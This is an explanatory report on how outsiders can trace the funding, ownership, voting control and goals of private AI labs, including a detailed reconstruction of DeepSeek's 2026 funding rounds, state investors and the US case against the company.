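# Who owns and funds private AI labs, what they aim to build, and how outsiders can tell

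## Funding, ownership, control and goals: what outsiders can look up

A private AI lab is a company that develops advanced AI models and is not owned by the state. A lab that sells its shares on a stock exchange, as several did in 2026, still counts as private. Examples of private labs include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Zhipu in China. Private labs compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though each lab defines it differently.

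Who owns and funds private AI labs matters to people who cannot see the labs' accounts. Governments write export rules that depend on a company's ownership, competition authorities examine the stakes that large technology firms hold in labs, and labs plan around what they think their rivals want. All of them rely partly on guesses, because a company that has not listed its shares has to tell the public very little about its owners.

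### Four questions about one company

Finding out who is behind an AI lab involves four questions: who supplied the money, who owns the economic interest (the right to profits and to the proceeds of a sale), who holds the votes, and what the company is trying to build. In a corner shop, the shopkeeper is the answer to the first three and can tell you the fourth, but the answers for a lab can be much more complicated.

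In an invented example, a lab called Larch has spent $1 billion, including $800 million borrowed from Norvane, a cloud-computing company that holds no shares in it. Larch has issued 100 million shares. An investment fund called Birch owns 60 million, employees and small investors own 30 million, and the founder owns 10 million. The founder's shares carry 20 votes each and everyone else's carry one, so the founder casts 200 million of the 290 million votes, or 69 percent, with a tenth of the shares. A charitable foundation holds one extra share, which carries no claim on profits. Its only power is to block changes to the clause in Larch's charter that commits the company to building general AI for medical research.

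Most of the money came from Norvane, most of the profits would go to Birch, the founder wins every ordinary vote, and the foundation protects the purpose. A newspaper could accurately call the lab "Norvane-funded", "majority-owned by Birch" or "founder-controlled", but evidence for one of these descriptions does not establish another. A regulator who looked only at shareholdings would rank the founder far behind Birch and miss Norvane, although a lender who can call in $800 million may have more say in a bad year than any shareholder. Real labs have such features too. Anthropic, for example, has more than one class of share.

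### Effective ownership

Birch has owners of its own, so its 60 percent stake doesn't show which people ultimately own the company. A person's effective ownership is the share they hold directly plus the share they hold through other entities, which is calculated by multiplying the ownership percentages at each step between the person and the company.

Suppose Ms Ortega owns 60 percent of a holding company, Alder. Alder put up half of Birch's capital and has a right to half its profits. Birch owns 60 percent of Larch. Her share of Larch through this chain is 60% × 50% × 60% = 18 percent. She also bought 3 million Larch shares in her own name, which add 3 percent, so her effective ownership is 21 percent.

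When a person owns part of a company through several chains, their total stake is the sum of their stakes through each chain. FinCEN's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2025), a handbook from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, gives an example in which two companies each own half of a third. One individual owns 30 percent of the first company and 25 percent of the second, and so owns 50% × 30% + 50% × 25% = 27.5 percent of the third. FinCEN's threshold for counting someone as an owner is 25 percent, which neither chain reaches alone. An investigator who found only one of the two companies would therefore wrongly conclude that this person fell below the threshold.

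Votes do not multiply in this way. Birch is a limited partnership, in which outside investors such as Alder supply the money and a general partner makes the decisions, including how to vote Birch's 60 million shares. Ms Ortega votes only her own 3 million of the 290 million shares, so she has about 1 percent of the votes despite having 21 percent of the profits. Voting power can also exceed an owner's effective stake. Someone who owns 51 percent of a company that owns 51 percent of a second company that owns 51 percent of a lab has an effective stake of about 13 percent, but can normally win an ordinary shareholder vote at every level.

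Where some shares carry more votes than others, FinCEN calculates a person's percentage of the votes and percentage of the value and uses the larger, which for Larch's founder would be 69 percent rather than 10. It treats options and convertible loans as if their holders had already turned them into shares. It also counts anyone with "substantial control", even if they own no shares. In one of its examples, a director who owns no stock is a beneficial owner, while two investors with an effective 12.5 percent each are not. FinCEN excludes people whose only claim is repayment of a debt, so Norvane's loan would not count.

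Ms Ortega's 21 percent is a decent estimate of her stake, but it could also be a poor guide to how much money she would receive. General partners usually take a cut of the profits before their investors do, and some classes of shares are paid first when a company is sold. The terms of both arrangements are in private contracts.

### The records, from most to least reliable

A record is more trustworthy if someone other than its author has checked it and the author faces consequences if it is false. The best record by that standard is a prospectus, the disclosure document that a company must publish before selling shares to the public. In the United States it is part of a filing called Form S-1. It contains audited accounts and a table of directors, top executives and anyone who holds more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares, and investors can sue over a material falsehood. However,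 the auditors vouch only for the accounts. The ownership table relies on what the company knows and what its shareholders have told it, and it need not include a 4 percent holder. The company may also black out sensitive terms in the contracts it attaches. A lab publishes a prospectus late in its life, if at all.

How much outsiders can learn from a company registry depends almost entirely on the country. Barboza (2025), in *The Essential Database of Chinese Companies*, ranks China's corporate ownership records among the most detailed in the world. Millions of Chinese companies must file them, and he used the filings to trace DeepSeek to its founder and the founder's partners at a hedge fund. Barboza runs a firm that sells a tool for searching this data, so he has a reason to praise it. Still, the Chinese records reveal far more about ownership than those in Delaware, where a large share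 of American companies incorporate. Delaware collects a company's charter, the name of an agent who receives legal papers and a yearly report that names the directors, but it does not ask for a list of shareholders. Chinese filings cannot, however, show a private agreement under which the registered holder keeps shares for somebody else or votes them as somebody else directs.

American companies that raise money privately often file a Form D, a short notice to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. It lists the amount sought, the amount raised so far, the number of investors, and the names of directors and executives. It does not include the price per share or name the investors as such. Nobody audits the form, and companies can sometimes raise money under an exemption that doesn't require one. A Form D is therefore decent evidence that a funding round took place,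 but it provides almost no evidence of who invested.

Nonprofit tax returns are useful when a charity founded a lab or holds a stake in one. In the US, anyone can read the charity's return, Form 990, which lists its income, spending, top salaries and related companies. The public copy usually omits donors' names and can appear a year or more after the events it covers.

An investor's accounts can reveal information that a lab doesn't publish. If a listed company owns 25 percent of a lab and reports $300 million as its share of the lab's losses, the lab lost about $1.2 billion. Accounting rules require a separate figure only when the investor is large enough and the stake matters enough. The investor's auditors check this figure, so it is more reliable than the lab's own announcements. A fund may instead report its own estimate of what its stake is worth, and it benefits if that estimate is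 high.

Court exhibits are strong evidence for individual facts but not for a company's whole story. An email that a founder wrote privately, years before any lawsuit, can be better evidence of intent than anything in a prospectus. But the parties choose which documents to put before the court, each trying to damage the other, and the exhibits show the company only up to the time of the dispute.

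Company announcements are usually accurate but incomplete. A company may announce that a fund "led" a round without disclosing how much the fund paid, what rights it received, or whether the headline sum is cash, computing credit or a promise that depends on later conditions.

Leaks rank below the other sources. A leaked shareholder list (a cap table) may be genuine and answer every question, but an outsider usually cannot tell whether it is complete or current, or why someone leaked it. Rumour ranks lower still. Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* describes forum users who suspected that the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, was behind DeepSeek. One of them noted that DeepSeek's Beijing office was at number 2 on a street where an academy institute was at number 6. The foundation found no evidence to confirm the link.

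### The Corporate Transparency Act

The United States tried for a while to fill the gap that state registries leave. In the Federal Register's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022), FinCEN observed that few American jurisdictions make companies disclose their beneficial owners, the people who own or control them. Congress had passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to change that, requiring companies to report to FinCEN every individual who held at least 25 percent or exercised substantial control.

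Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, trace what happened next. Reporting began on 1 January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. Courts blocked the rule nationwide in late 2024 and early 2025. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury said it would stop enforcing the Act against US citizens and domestic companies, and on 26 March FinCEN published an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, but could leave out their American owners. This left about 20,000 companies that had to report, or 0.06 percent of the original number. A final rule made these changes permanent on 14 August 2026.

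The U.S. Department of the Treasury defends the rule on grounds of cost. In its *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent said that the rule relieves millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security. Two county prosecutors who have sued over the rule respond that investigators cannot know in advance which companies will matter, so the records are valuable only if the government collects them before anyone is under suspicion. Their argument seems right, but it does not settle whether the records were worth requiring 32 million filings.

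CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* links the rollback to Elon Musk, who founded and owns xAI. In March 2025 a comedian asked Musk to get the rule scrapped. Musk replied that he could look into it, and a day later the Treasury suspended enforcement. Three Democratic lawmakers later wrote that Musk "uses a network of dozens of secretive companies" that the Act might have covered. The timing is weak evidence that he caused the suspension, because courts had already frozen the rule once and many Republicans had long wanted the law gone. Neither the Treasury nor Musk's spokesperson answered the outlet's questions about his role.

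The Act would probably have told outsiders little about AI labs, because its database was never open to the public, including journalists and rival labs. According to FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), freedom-of-information requests could not be used to obtain its records, and access was limited to federal security and law-enforcement agencies, Treasury officials, regulators, banks with duties to check their customers, local police with a court's authorisation, and foreign authorities that applied through a US agency.

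The Act also had 23 exemptions from the start. One exempted companies with more than 20 full-time staff in the United States, an American office and over $5 million in yearly domestic sales, which would include any large American lab with paying customers. A young lab with a billion dollars from investors and no product to sell would have had to report, unless another exemption applied. So would some of the shell companies through which people hold stakes in labs, although many investment funds were exempt. A lab that has sold shares to dozens of investors may have no one who owns 25 percent, so its report would mostly have listed its executives and directors. The rollback took away a tool for government investigators tracing a suspicious shareholder. They can still turn to banks, which must ask certain business customers about their owners when they open an account, but the prosecutors complain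 that this means subpoenaing one bank after another.

The exemption was still in force in late November 2026, but it may not prove permanent. The rule changes the regulations but not the statute, as National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* points out, so a later administration could bring reporting back. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review an appeals court decision that had upheld the Act, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026). Three weeks later 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the final rule. The states complain that FinCEN has exempted 99.9 percent of businesses from a law that Congress wrote to cover them, according to Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026).

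American companies had filed about 15 million reports before the exemption, and FinCEN plans to delete them all at once, by February 2027 according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. The states and the county prosecutors have asked judges to stop the deletion. If the deletion goes ahead, a future government that wanted the information would have to collect it again.

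### Three kinds of evidence about goals

Unlike an ownership percentage, a lab's goal may not be a definite fact, because a lab with a thousand employees can pursue several aims at once and drop one without telling anybody. Outsiders can look at the company's statements, the obligations in its charter, and its spending, hiring and releases.

Outsiders can find a lab's goals named outright only in its statements, and statements are easy to make. A founder who talks about general AI may be trying to recruit researchers who want to work on it, or to justify a valuation that an ordinary software business could not support. The same founder may sound far more modest in front of a regulator. Two labs that promise artificial general intelligence (AGI) may also mean different things by it, such as software that handles most office work or a machine that makes scientific discoveries unaided.

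A charter has legal force, but most charters don't commit a company to a specific goal. Delaware lets a corporation state its purpose as any lawful activity, and that is the usual wording. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, has to be more specific. However, Delaware lets only shareholders above a minimum holding sue the directors for neglecting that balance, so the public the company is supposed to serve cannot sue. The board and a majority of the votes can also normally rewrite a charter. Without the foundation's special share, Larch's founder would need only a friendly board to drop medical research. A charity's charter is more binding because a state attorney general can go to court to enforce it.

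Conduct is the hardest of the three to fake, which is the best reason to trust it. The Jamestown Foundation argues that outsiders might have anticipated DeepSeek's rise. By 2021 its parent hedge fund had put more than 1 billion yuan (about $137 million) into two computing clusters, and job adverts for DeepSeek's Beijing office promised researchers access to top-end computing power. This is good evidence of growing ability but weaker evidence of purpose, because a hedge fund that trades by algorithm could also have wanted the clusters for trading.

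Spending figures also mislead because they depend on what the person quoting them counts. DeepSeek claimed to have trained a model for under $6 million, while industry estimates that the foundation cites put its total investment in servers near $1.6 billion. Both could be roughly true, because the first figure covers one training run and the second covers all the servers the company has bought.

Official recognition is even easier to overinterpret. The foundation counts as a sign of ties to the Chinese state that a DeepSeek affiliate held the title of national "high-tech enterprise", which can bring tax breaks and funding. According to its notes, 8,463 companies in Zhejiang province received the title in 2020, and the number had risen to 13,191 by 2023. So many companies hold the title that it is almost no evidence that the state steers any one of them.

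A lab's actions are the strongest evidence of its goal when other goals would explain them poorly. Buying chips is weak evidence because any AI business does it. If a lab turned away paying customers to keep its chips for research, that would be much better evidence.

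## DeepSeek's owners and investors, 2023 to 2026

DeepSeek is an AI lab in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It became famous in January 2025, when its models came close to the best American ones at what seemed a small fraction of the cost. It took no money from outside investors until 2026, when it raised about 156 billion yuan (roughly $23 billion) in two rounds within about five months, including about 20 billion yuan from its founder, Liang Wenfeng.

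DeepSeek has published almost nothing about these deals. Most of the figures come from reporters' anonymous sources, but outsiders can check many of them against China's company registry, and most of those match. Two figures that newspapers repeated widely, Liang's stake in April and the company's value in November, are probably wrong.

### Money from a hedge fund

Liang made his fortune from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. He founded DeepSeek in July 2023, and High-Flyer's profits funded it for years, according to Liu in *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital*.

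High-Flyer funded DeepSeek but has not been a registered shareholder since at least August 2023, though newspapers often call it the parent company. In that month a partnership called Ningbo Chengen became DeepSeek's investor and the company's registered capital changed to 10 million yuan, according to Exovera's *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), a profile that draws on Chinese company records. The partnership, which belongs to Liang and a few colleagues from the hedge fund, came to hold 99 percent of DeepSeek, and Liang held 1 percent in his own name.

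In two interviews with Waves, a publication of the Chinese business-news company 36Kr, Liang explained why he avoided other investors. In May 2023 he said that venture capital funds want quick commercial products and a way to sell their shares, which made them a poor match for a company that put research first. In July 2024 he said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money soon. He said the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

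By April 2026 money mattered more to DeepSeek. Liu lists rising training costs, tougher competition and the loss of key researchers to ByteDance and Xiaomi. 陳 reports in *DeepSeek註冊資本大增50%！梁文鋒持股從1%變34%*, an article on a Taiwanese financial site, that DeepSeek's own technical report put the strongest version of V4, the model it released that month, three to six months behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. 陳 also suggests that Liang wanted a market price for the company's shares to keep his best staff. This makes sense, because employees can't easily compare their shares with a rival's offer if the company has never sold any to outsiders.

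### The April 2026 registry change

Three days after the V4 release, DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 10 million to 15 million yuan. Registered capital is the nominal sum that shareholders commit to a company. Each yuan works like a share, and an investor may pay thousands of times its face value. Liang took the entire increase, which raised his direct stake from 1 to 34 percent and reduced Ningbo Chengen's from 99 to 66 percent. Liu, using the corporate data service Tianyancha, reported that Liang's effective ownership "now stands at 84.3 percent".

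One can test this figure by working back to Liang's share of the partnership. If 84.3 percent describes the position after the change, his share of the partnership was (84.3 − 34) ÷ 66, or about 76 percent. Before the change, he would then have held 1 percent directly and 76 percent of 99 percent indirectly, a total of about 76 percent. But the press had been reporting his stake as 84 percent since early 2025.

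If 84.3 percent instead describes Liang's stake before the change, he held (84.3 − 1) ÷ 99, or about 84.1 percent, of the partnership. After the change he would have held 34 percent directly and 84.1 percent of the other 66 percent through the partnership, for a total of 89.5 percent. The Wall Street Journal, in a June article that Mint republished, said Liang had held "nearly 90%" before DeepSeek's first funding round. The Journal's figure came from people familiar with the deal, so it gives some independent support to the second reading.

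A later figure supports the same conclusion. In November, IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* put Liang's total stake at 67.42 percent of a company that by then had 19.919 million yuan of registered capital. That is exactly the total he would have if he owned 84.1 percent of the partnership, whereas owning 76 percent would give him about 63.5 percent. The match isn't proof, because whoever calculated the November figure may have used the same data service. Still, the most likely explanation is that Tianyancha updated the direct stakes in April but left the old total beside them, and that reporters copied both.

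The extra shares took Liang's direct stake above a third. Digitimes' *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* points out that under Chinese company law a holder of more than a third can block changes to the charter, mergers and other decisions that need a two-thirds majority. This veto seems weak as a full explanation of why he wanted the shares, because he already controlled the partnership, and Tianyancha credited him with 100 percent of the votes, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*. His direct stake also fell back below a third as soon as outsiders bought in. The change had a more lasting effect on his partners from the hedge fund, whose combined share of DeepSeek dropped from 15.7 to 10.5 percent.

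### The first outside round

DeepSeek closed its first funding round in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang supplied about 20 billion of this. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, put in 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital 3 billion each. HK01's *美媒：DeepSeek完成首輪逾¥500億融資 特殊架構保梁文鋒控權* reports these sums, citing The Information, an American technology publication. The Journal's article in Mint gives the same figure for Liang's contribution. Daily Sabah's *DeepSeek reportedly valued at over $50B after 1st funding round* reports that the companies all declined to comment or did not reply when the news agency AFP asked them.

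The terms strongly favoured Liang. Outside investors put their money into a limited partnership that he manages, and they got no votes in DeepSeek. They cannot sell their stakes for five years. In return, HK01 reports, they have the right to see financial information and to invest early in later rounds. DeepSeek also checked who was behind the participating investment funds, to prevent unidentified owners from holding shares.

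One investor, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, was exempt from most of these restrictions. The fund, which was set up in early 2025 and is backed by the Chinese government, invested about 1 billion yuan ($150 million) directly in DeepSeek. It has voting rights and no lock-up. According to the Journal, the fund had considered a far larger role, at one point including leading the round. Nobody has explained publicly whether Liang, the fund or someone else in the government decided on the smaller sum.

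Registry records confirm part of this account. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*, an article by 刘 (2026) for the Shanghai business-news company Yicai, reports that the first-round investors entered through a partnership called Hangzhou Chengli. Liang owns 99 percent of the partnership's general partner, Hangzhou Chengce. The lock-up and the information rights are in private contracts, so outsiders must rely on anonymous sources for those terms.

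Reports also disagreed about what the investors thought DeepSeek was worth. One source told Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, that the company was worth about 400 billion yuan after the round, while 刘 gives a figure near 330 billion. The best evidence came from a luggage maker. Anhui Korrun, a listed company, told its stock exchange in July that a fund it had invested in had spent 2.9 billion yuan on an indirect 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek. Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026), worked out that this valued DeepSeek at 350.88 billion yuan. (The headline is in Singapore dollars.)

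Oddly, Korrun's price suggests that Liang received no new shares for his 20 billion yuan. Between April and November, DeepSeek's registered capital grew from 15 million to 16.447 million yuan, so the June investors received 8.8 percent of the company. At Korrun's price, that stake cost about 30.9 billion yuan, which is almost exactly what the outside investors alone reportedly paid.

Liang's 20 billion yuan most likely paid for the shares he took in April. If so, he would have bought a third of the company at a valuation of 60 billion yuan, close to the $10 billion (68 billion yuan) that DeepSeek was reportedly seeking from outsiders at the time, and paid less than a fifth of what Tencent paid per share two months later. Alternatively, he may have given DeepSeek the money without taking shares for it. The registry records how much each shareholder holds but not what they paid, so until DeepSeek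 publishes accounts, outsiders can't confirm what Liang received for putting the most money into the round.

### The second round

DeepSeek started talks on another round in mid-July. It first sought 50 billion yuan, then 80 billion, and raised about 100 billion, according to *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* put the total at nearly $16 billion, and Chinese reports gave the figure as 105.5 billion yuan.

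The registry did not reflect the round until 17 November, when it listed a new shareholder, Hangzhou Chengyan, with 17.265 percent of DeepSeek. Hangzhou Chengyan is another partnership under Liang's company Hangzhou Chengce, and it had just taken in 31 outside partners. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* notes that the filing does not disclose how much they paid. The partners registered a commitment of 3.44 billion yuan, but this is another nominal figure, and it differs from the size of the round by a factor of about 30.

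Readers can use the filing to check the valuation. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, cites a report that Tencent paid 10 billion yuan. Tencent holds 9.5653 percent of Hangzhou Chengyan, so the whole partnership collected about 104.5 billion. If that bought 17.265 percent of DeepSeek, the company was worth about 605.5 billion yuan (some $90 billion), including the new money. This equals a round 500 billion before the deal plus the 105.5 billion raised. Most newspapers gave 615.5 billion, which looks like one wrong digit that reporters copied from each other. etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* gave 607.8 billion. The error is under 2 percent and changes nothing important, but it shows that a widely reported figure may have had little independent checking.

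About 1 billion yuan of the reported 105.5 billion did not pass through the partnership. The registry shows a matching gap. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3.471 million yuan, but Hangzhou Chengyan took only 3.439 million, and the rest, 0.16 percent of the company, went to another investor. Articles on the filing concentrated on the 31 partners and did not identify this buyer. It may have been the national AI fund investing again, since in June the fund was the only outsider allowed to invest directly and put in about the same amount.

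The table below shows the whole sequence, assuming that Liang still holds 84.1 percent of Ningbo Chengen and received no new shares in June.

| Share of DeepSeek, percent | Before April 2026 | After April | After June | After November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, in his own name | 1.0 | 34.0 | 31.0 | 25.6 |
| Liang, through Ningbo Chengen | 83.3 | 55.5 | 50.6 | 41.8 |
| **Liang, total** | **84.3** | **89.5** | **81.6** | **67.4** |
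| Other partners in Ningbo Chengen | 15.7 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| First-round investors | 0 | 0 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Second-round investors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.4 |

Liang's voting control has hardly changed. 郑 reports that the second-round investors also have no votes. If Liang still controls Ningbo Chengen, he controls more than 99 percent of the votes through his own shares, that partnership's shares and those of both investor partnerships.

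Investors accepted this because more of them wanted to invest than DeepSeek wanted to take. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), an article in the financial newspaper STAR Market Daily, reports that some asked for better terms through their fund managers and were told there was no room to negotiate. Those who invested received little information about the company. DeepSeek also vetted the investors behind the funds and turned down one whose money several fund managers had wanted.

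### How much of DeepSeek the Chinese state owns

刘 cites unnamed media reports that state investors supplied 27 percent of the money in the second round. The national AI fund's 1 billion yuan made up about 2 percent of the first round. Both percentages are shares of the money raised in a round, and the state owns far less than a quarter of DeepSeek itself.

杨's list of each partner's share of Hangzhou Chengyan makes the 27 percent believable. China Mobile and CITIC Securities have 7.7 percent each, a fund linked to the insurer China Life has 4.8, China Telecom has 2.9, and two vehicles linked to the investment bank CICC have 1.9 between them. These add up to about 25 percent. A fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC, which has large state shareholders, brings the total to 26.5 percent. If the unidentified buyer of the last 0.16 percent was also a state body, the state's share of the round was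 about 27 percent.

The total depends on what counts as state money. CITIC Securities is a listed company in which the state-owned CITIC group holds only a minority of shares, so counting its whole investment overstates the state's share. But some state money is hidden inside private funds. 杨 examined one such fund, run by the investment firm Monolith, and found 13 listed companies among its investors, including Mixue, a chain of bubble-tea shops, and Zijin Mining, whose largest shareholder is a state investment company.

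The identifiable state investors own about 5 percent of DeepSeek. They supplied 27 percent of the second round, which bought 17.4 percent of the company, so their share from that round is 4.7 percent. The national AI fund's June investment adds about 0.2 percent. Tencent alone owns about 4 percent. The state share of the money raised rose from 2 percent in the June round to 27 percent in the second partly because Liang's own money made up two-fifths of the June total. The national fund supplied about 3 percent of what outsiders paid in June.

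Nearly all of the state investors' 5 percent stake carries no votes. The national AI fund can vote its shares, but it has well under 1 percent, so Liang can outvote it on everything unless a private agreement gives it a veto. State investors also had to accept DeepSeek's terms. 杨 reports that at least one stayed out of the second round because its rules did not let it invest through such a structure, and DeepSeek did not change the structure. State shareholders are common in Chinese AI labs, including Zhipu, but DeepSeek's seem to have bargained for unusually little.

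The Chinese government can influence a Chinese company without owning shares in it. It decides which foreign chips the company may import, licenses its online services and can block its stock-market listing. Officials already had these powers in 2024, when the registry showed no state investor in DeepSeek. The new stakes are therefore weak evidence that the government's influence has grown, but better evidence that it wants DeepSeek to succeed and that Liang sees some benefit in having the support of state companies. China Mobile and China Telecom run large data centres and sell computing to other firms, so they could matter more to DeepSeek as business partners than as shareholders.

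American officials also allege that DeepSeek has military ties and hidden chips, and its list of shareholders can't settle either claim.

### What Liang says he is building

Liang has described the same goal for three years. In the 2023 interview he said DeepSeek was aiming at general AI and would concentrate on research rather than applications. In 2024 he said it would keep its models open, meaning anyone can download and modify them, because a strong technical ecosystem mattered more to the company than secrecy.

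He told investors much the same before they paid. At an online meeting in May 2026, he said repeatedly that he was committed to general AI and that DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would make models more intelligent, and nothing else, a source told Jiang. The Journal's article in Mint also reports that he promised investors he would keep pursuing general AI and develop open-source technology.

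A supposed transcript of a four-hour meeting with investors also circulated in China. In it, Liang says that he and the first few dozen employees never set out to get rich or take the company public, and that a company's vision is what it does rather than a slogan on the wall. Gelonghui's copy, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, carries a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. The transcript is more credible because it fits what Jiang's source described, but a forger could have based it on the same news.

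Liang's promises to investors are only moderately good evidence. A founder risks very little by telling a magazine that he doesn't care about profit, but saying so to people who are about to give him billions of yuan might put them off. These investors, however, were competing to invest, and many of them may have wanted a company with enormous ambitions, so Liang could say what he liked with little risk.

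DeepSeek's conduct before 2026 is better evidence of its aims. The research firm Sacra estimates that DeepSeek's 2025 revenue was only about $7 million, even though it had one of the best-known chatbots in the world. It gave away its models, charged very little for access to them, and had no outside investors to impress. A company that wanted profits soon would be unlikely to do this. High-Flyer may have gained some recruits and expertise from the project, but it could have got those more cheaply.

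The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. In April DeepSeek released V4, the largest open model up to then, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. It then made a 75 percent discount on the stronger version permanent. Open models and low prices fit Liang's promises, but they also fit an ordinary plan to win customers before a listing and charge them more later. Sacra reports that DeepSeek raised prices in late summer and estimates that its revenue was running at $1 billion a year in September. According to the Journal, some investors had pressed for more ways to charge users, and DeepSeek was enlarging its teams for AI agents, software that carries out complex tasks for users.

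None of this contradicts the research goal. Even $1 billion a year would be small beside the $23 billion that DeepSeek raised, and the company told investors that the first round would pay for research and computing. Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times that DeepSeek has begun to spend more aggressively on data centres and open models, though any AI business needs data centres. A lab that trails the leaders has less to lose by sharing its work, so openness is an easy promise to keep for now. A clearer test will come if DeepSeek builds a model so far ahead of its rivals that giving it away costs the company a great deal of money.

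V4's use of Huawei chips could also reflect either government aims or commercial need. The Journal describes DeepSeek as aligned with the Chinese government's aim of technological self-sufficiency, and says it has helped Huawei and other Chinese firms make their chips better at running advanced models. But a private company that could not rely on buying the best American chips would have had good reason to do this without state encouragement.

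### The planned listing in Shanghai

According to 刘, Liang used to say that DeepSeek was in no hurry to list and did not exist to do so. In September 2026 Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare for a possible listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*. That month DeepSeek appointed its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, from the investment firm Hillhouse. 刘 cites market reports that the company plans to file a prospectus by the end of 2026 and begin trading in 2027, but DeepSeek hasn't confirmed any timetable.

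Liang may have changed his mind by choice or out of necessity. Investors who put in 136 billion yuan will eventually want to sell, and their five-year lock-up won't end before 2031. A listing before then would let DeepSeek raise more money and give its employees shares with a public price, while large sales by its investors would still be years away.

On 24 November, after the funding, DeepSeek added telecom services and the import and export of goods and technology to its permitted business in the company registry, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务*. The telecom categories cover data centres and online information services, so the change would suit a company that expects to sell more of either. DeepSeek also registered another change of investors that day, which the article does not explain.

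A prospectus should include details that the registry doesn't. It would have to name the controlling shareholder and explain how he exercises control, and audited accounts would show what Liang got for his 20 billion yuan and how much of the spending goes to research. It might also show whether the national AI fund has any special rights. However, CITIC Securities, which is preparing the listing, owns about 1.3 percent of DeepSeek through its investment arm and will profit if the shares sell at a high price.

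## The American case against DeepSeek and the evidence for it

American officials and lawmakers accuse DeepSeek of serving the Chinese state, helping China's military, obtaining chips that US rules bar from China, understating its own costs and copying American models. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, published the fullest public version of the case in an April 2025 report. Officials have since added to the case, mostly in anonymous interviews with Reuters, and DeepSeek has rarely replied.

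There is good evidence that DeepSeek stores its users' data in China and that Chinese military bodies use its models, and fairly good evidence that it learned from OpenAI's models without permission. DeepSeek may also have worked directly for the military and trained a model on smuggled chips, but the public evidence for both claims comes mainly from officials who would not say how they knew.

### Ties to the Chinese state

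The best evidence in the committee's report comes from DeepSeek's own privacy policy. The company's chatbot collects chat histories, device details and the way a person types, and sends them to China, where the law compels companies to share data with the authorities. The committee added that the security firm Feroot had found code in DeepSeek's login page that connects to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. It conceded that nobody had confirmed how much data went to China Mobile.

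In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was already sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. This is a much more serious claim than saying that DeepSeek keeps data where the government could demand it. The official offered no public evidence, and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about privacy.

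The committee also cited a test in which DeepSeek's chatbot suppressed or altered 85 percent of its answers on politically sensitive topics. Chinese law requires AI services to censor such answers, so the result shows that DeepSeek obeys the law but is little evidence of any special relationship with the state.

To show closer ties, the committee drew partly on research by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. The foundation's indicators include official titles, a role in drafting national standards, and a network of affiliated companies. These help identify state control only if they are much more common among state-controlled companies than among other successful Chinese companies, and none of them seems to be.

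DeepSeek's Beijing company was one of 30 "main drafting units" for a 2023 national standard on automated decisions that use personal data. Companies in many countries help write technical standards because they will have to follow them. A DeepSeek affiliate has a national "high-tech enterprise" title and a lesser title from the Hangzhou government, which gave the lesser one to 1,273 other companies.

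The affiliates support the committee's case even less, because they tie DeepSeek to the hedge fund High-Flyer rather than to a government ministry. The foundation traced DeepSeek's intellectual property to five companies: DeepSeek's own Beijing arm, two that carry the High-Flyer name, a fourth that Liang reportedly controls, and a fifth that shares the fourth's name. High-Flyer's AI company did take research space in Beijing at the same address as an investment arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but Google and Intel were also there.

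Liang's meeting with the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, in January 2025 is better evidence that the government took an interest in DeepSeek. Reuters reported that Liang sat among academics, officials and the heads of state-owned conglomerates and gave his opinions on government policy (*DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, Fidelity). But being invited to advise the government doesn't show that Liang takes orders from it.

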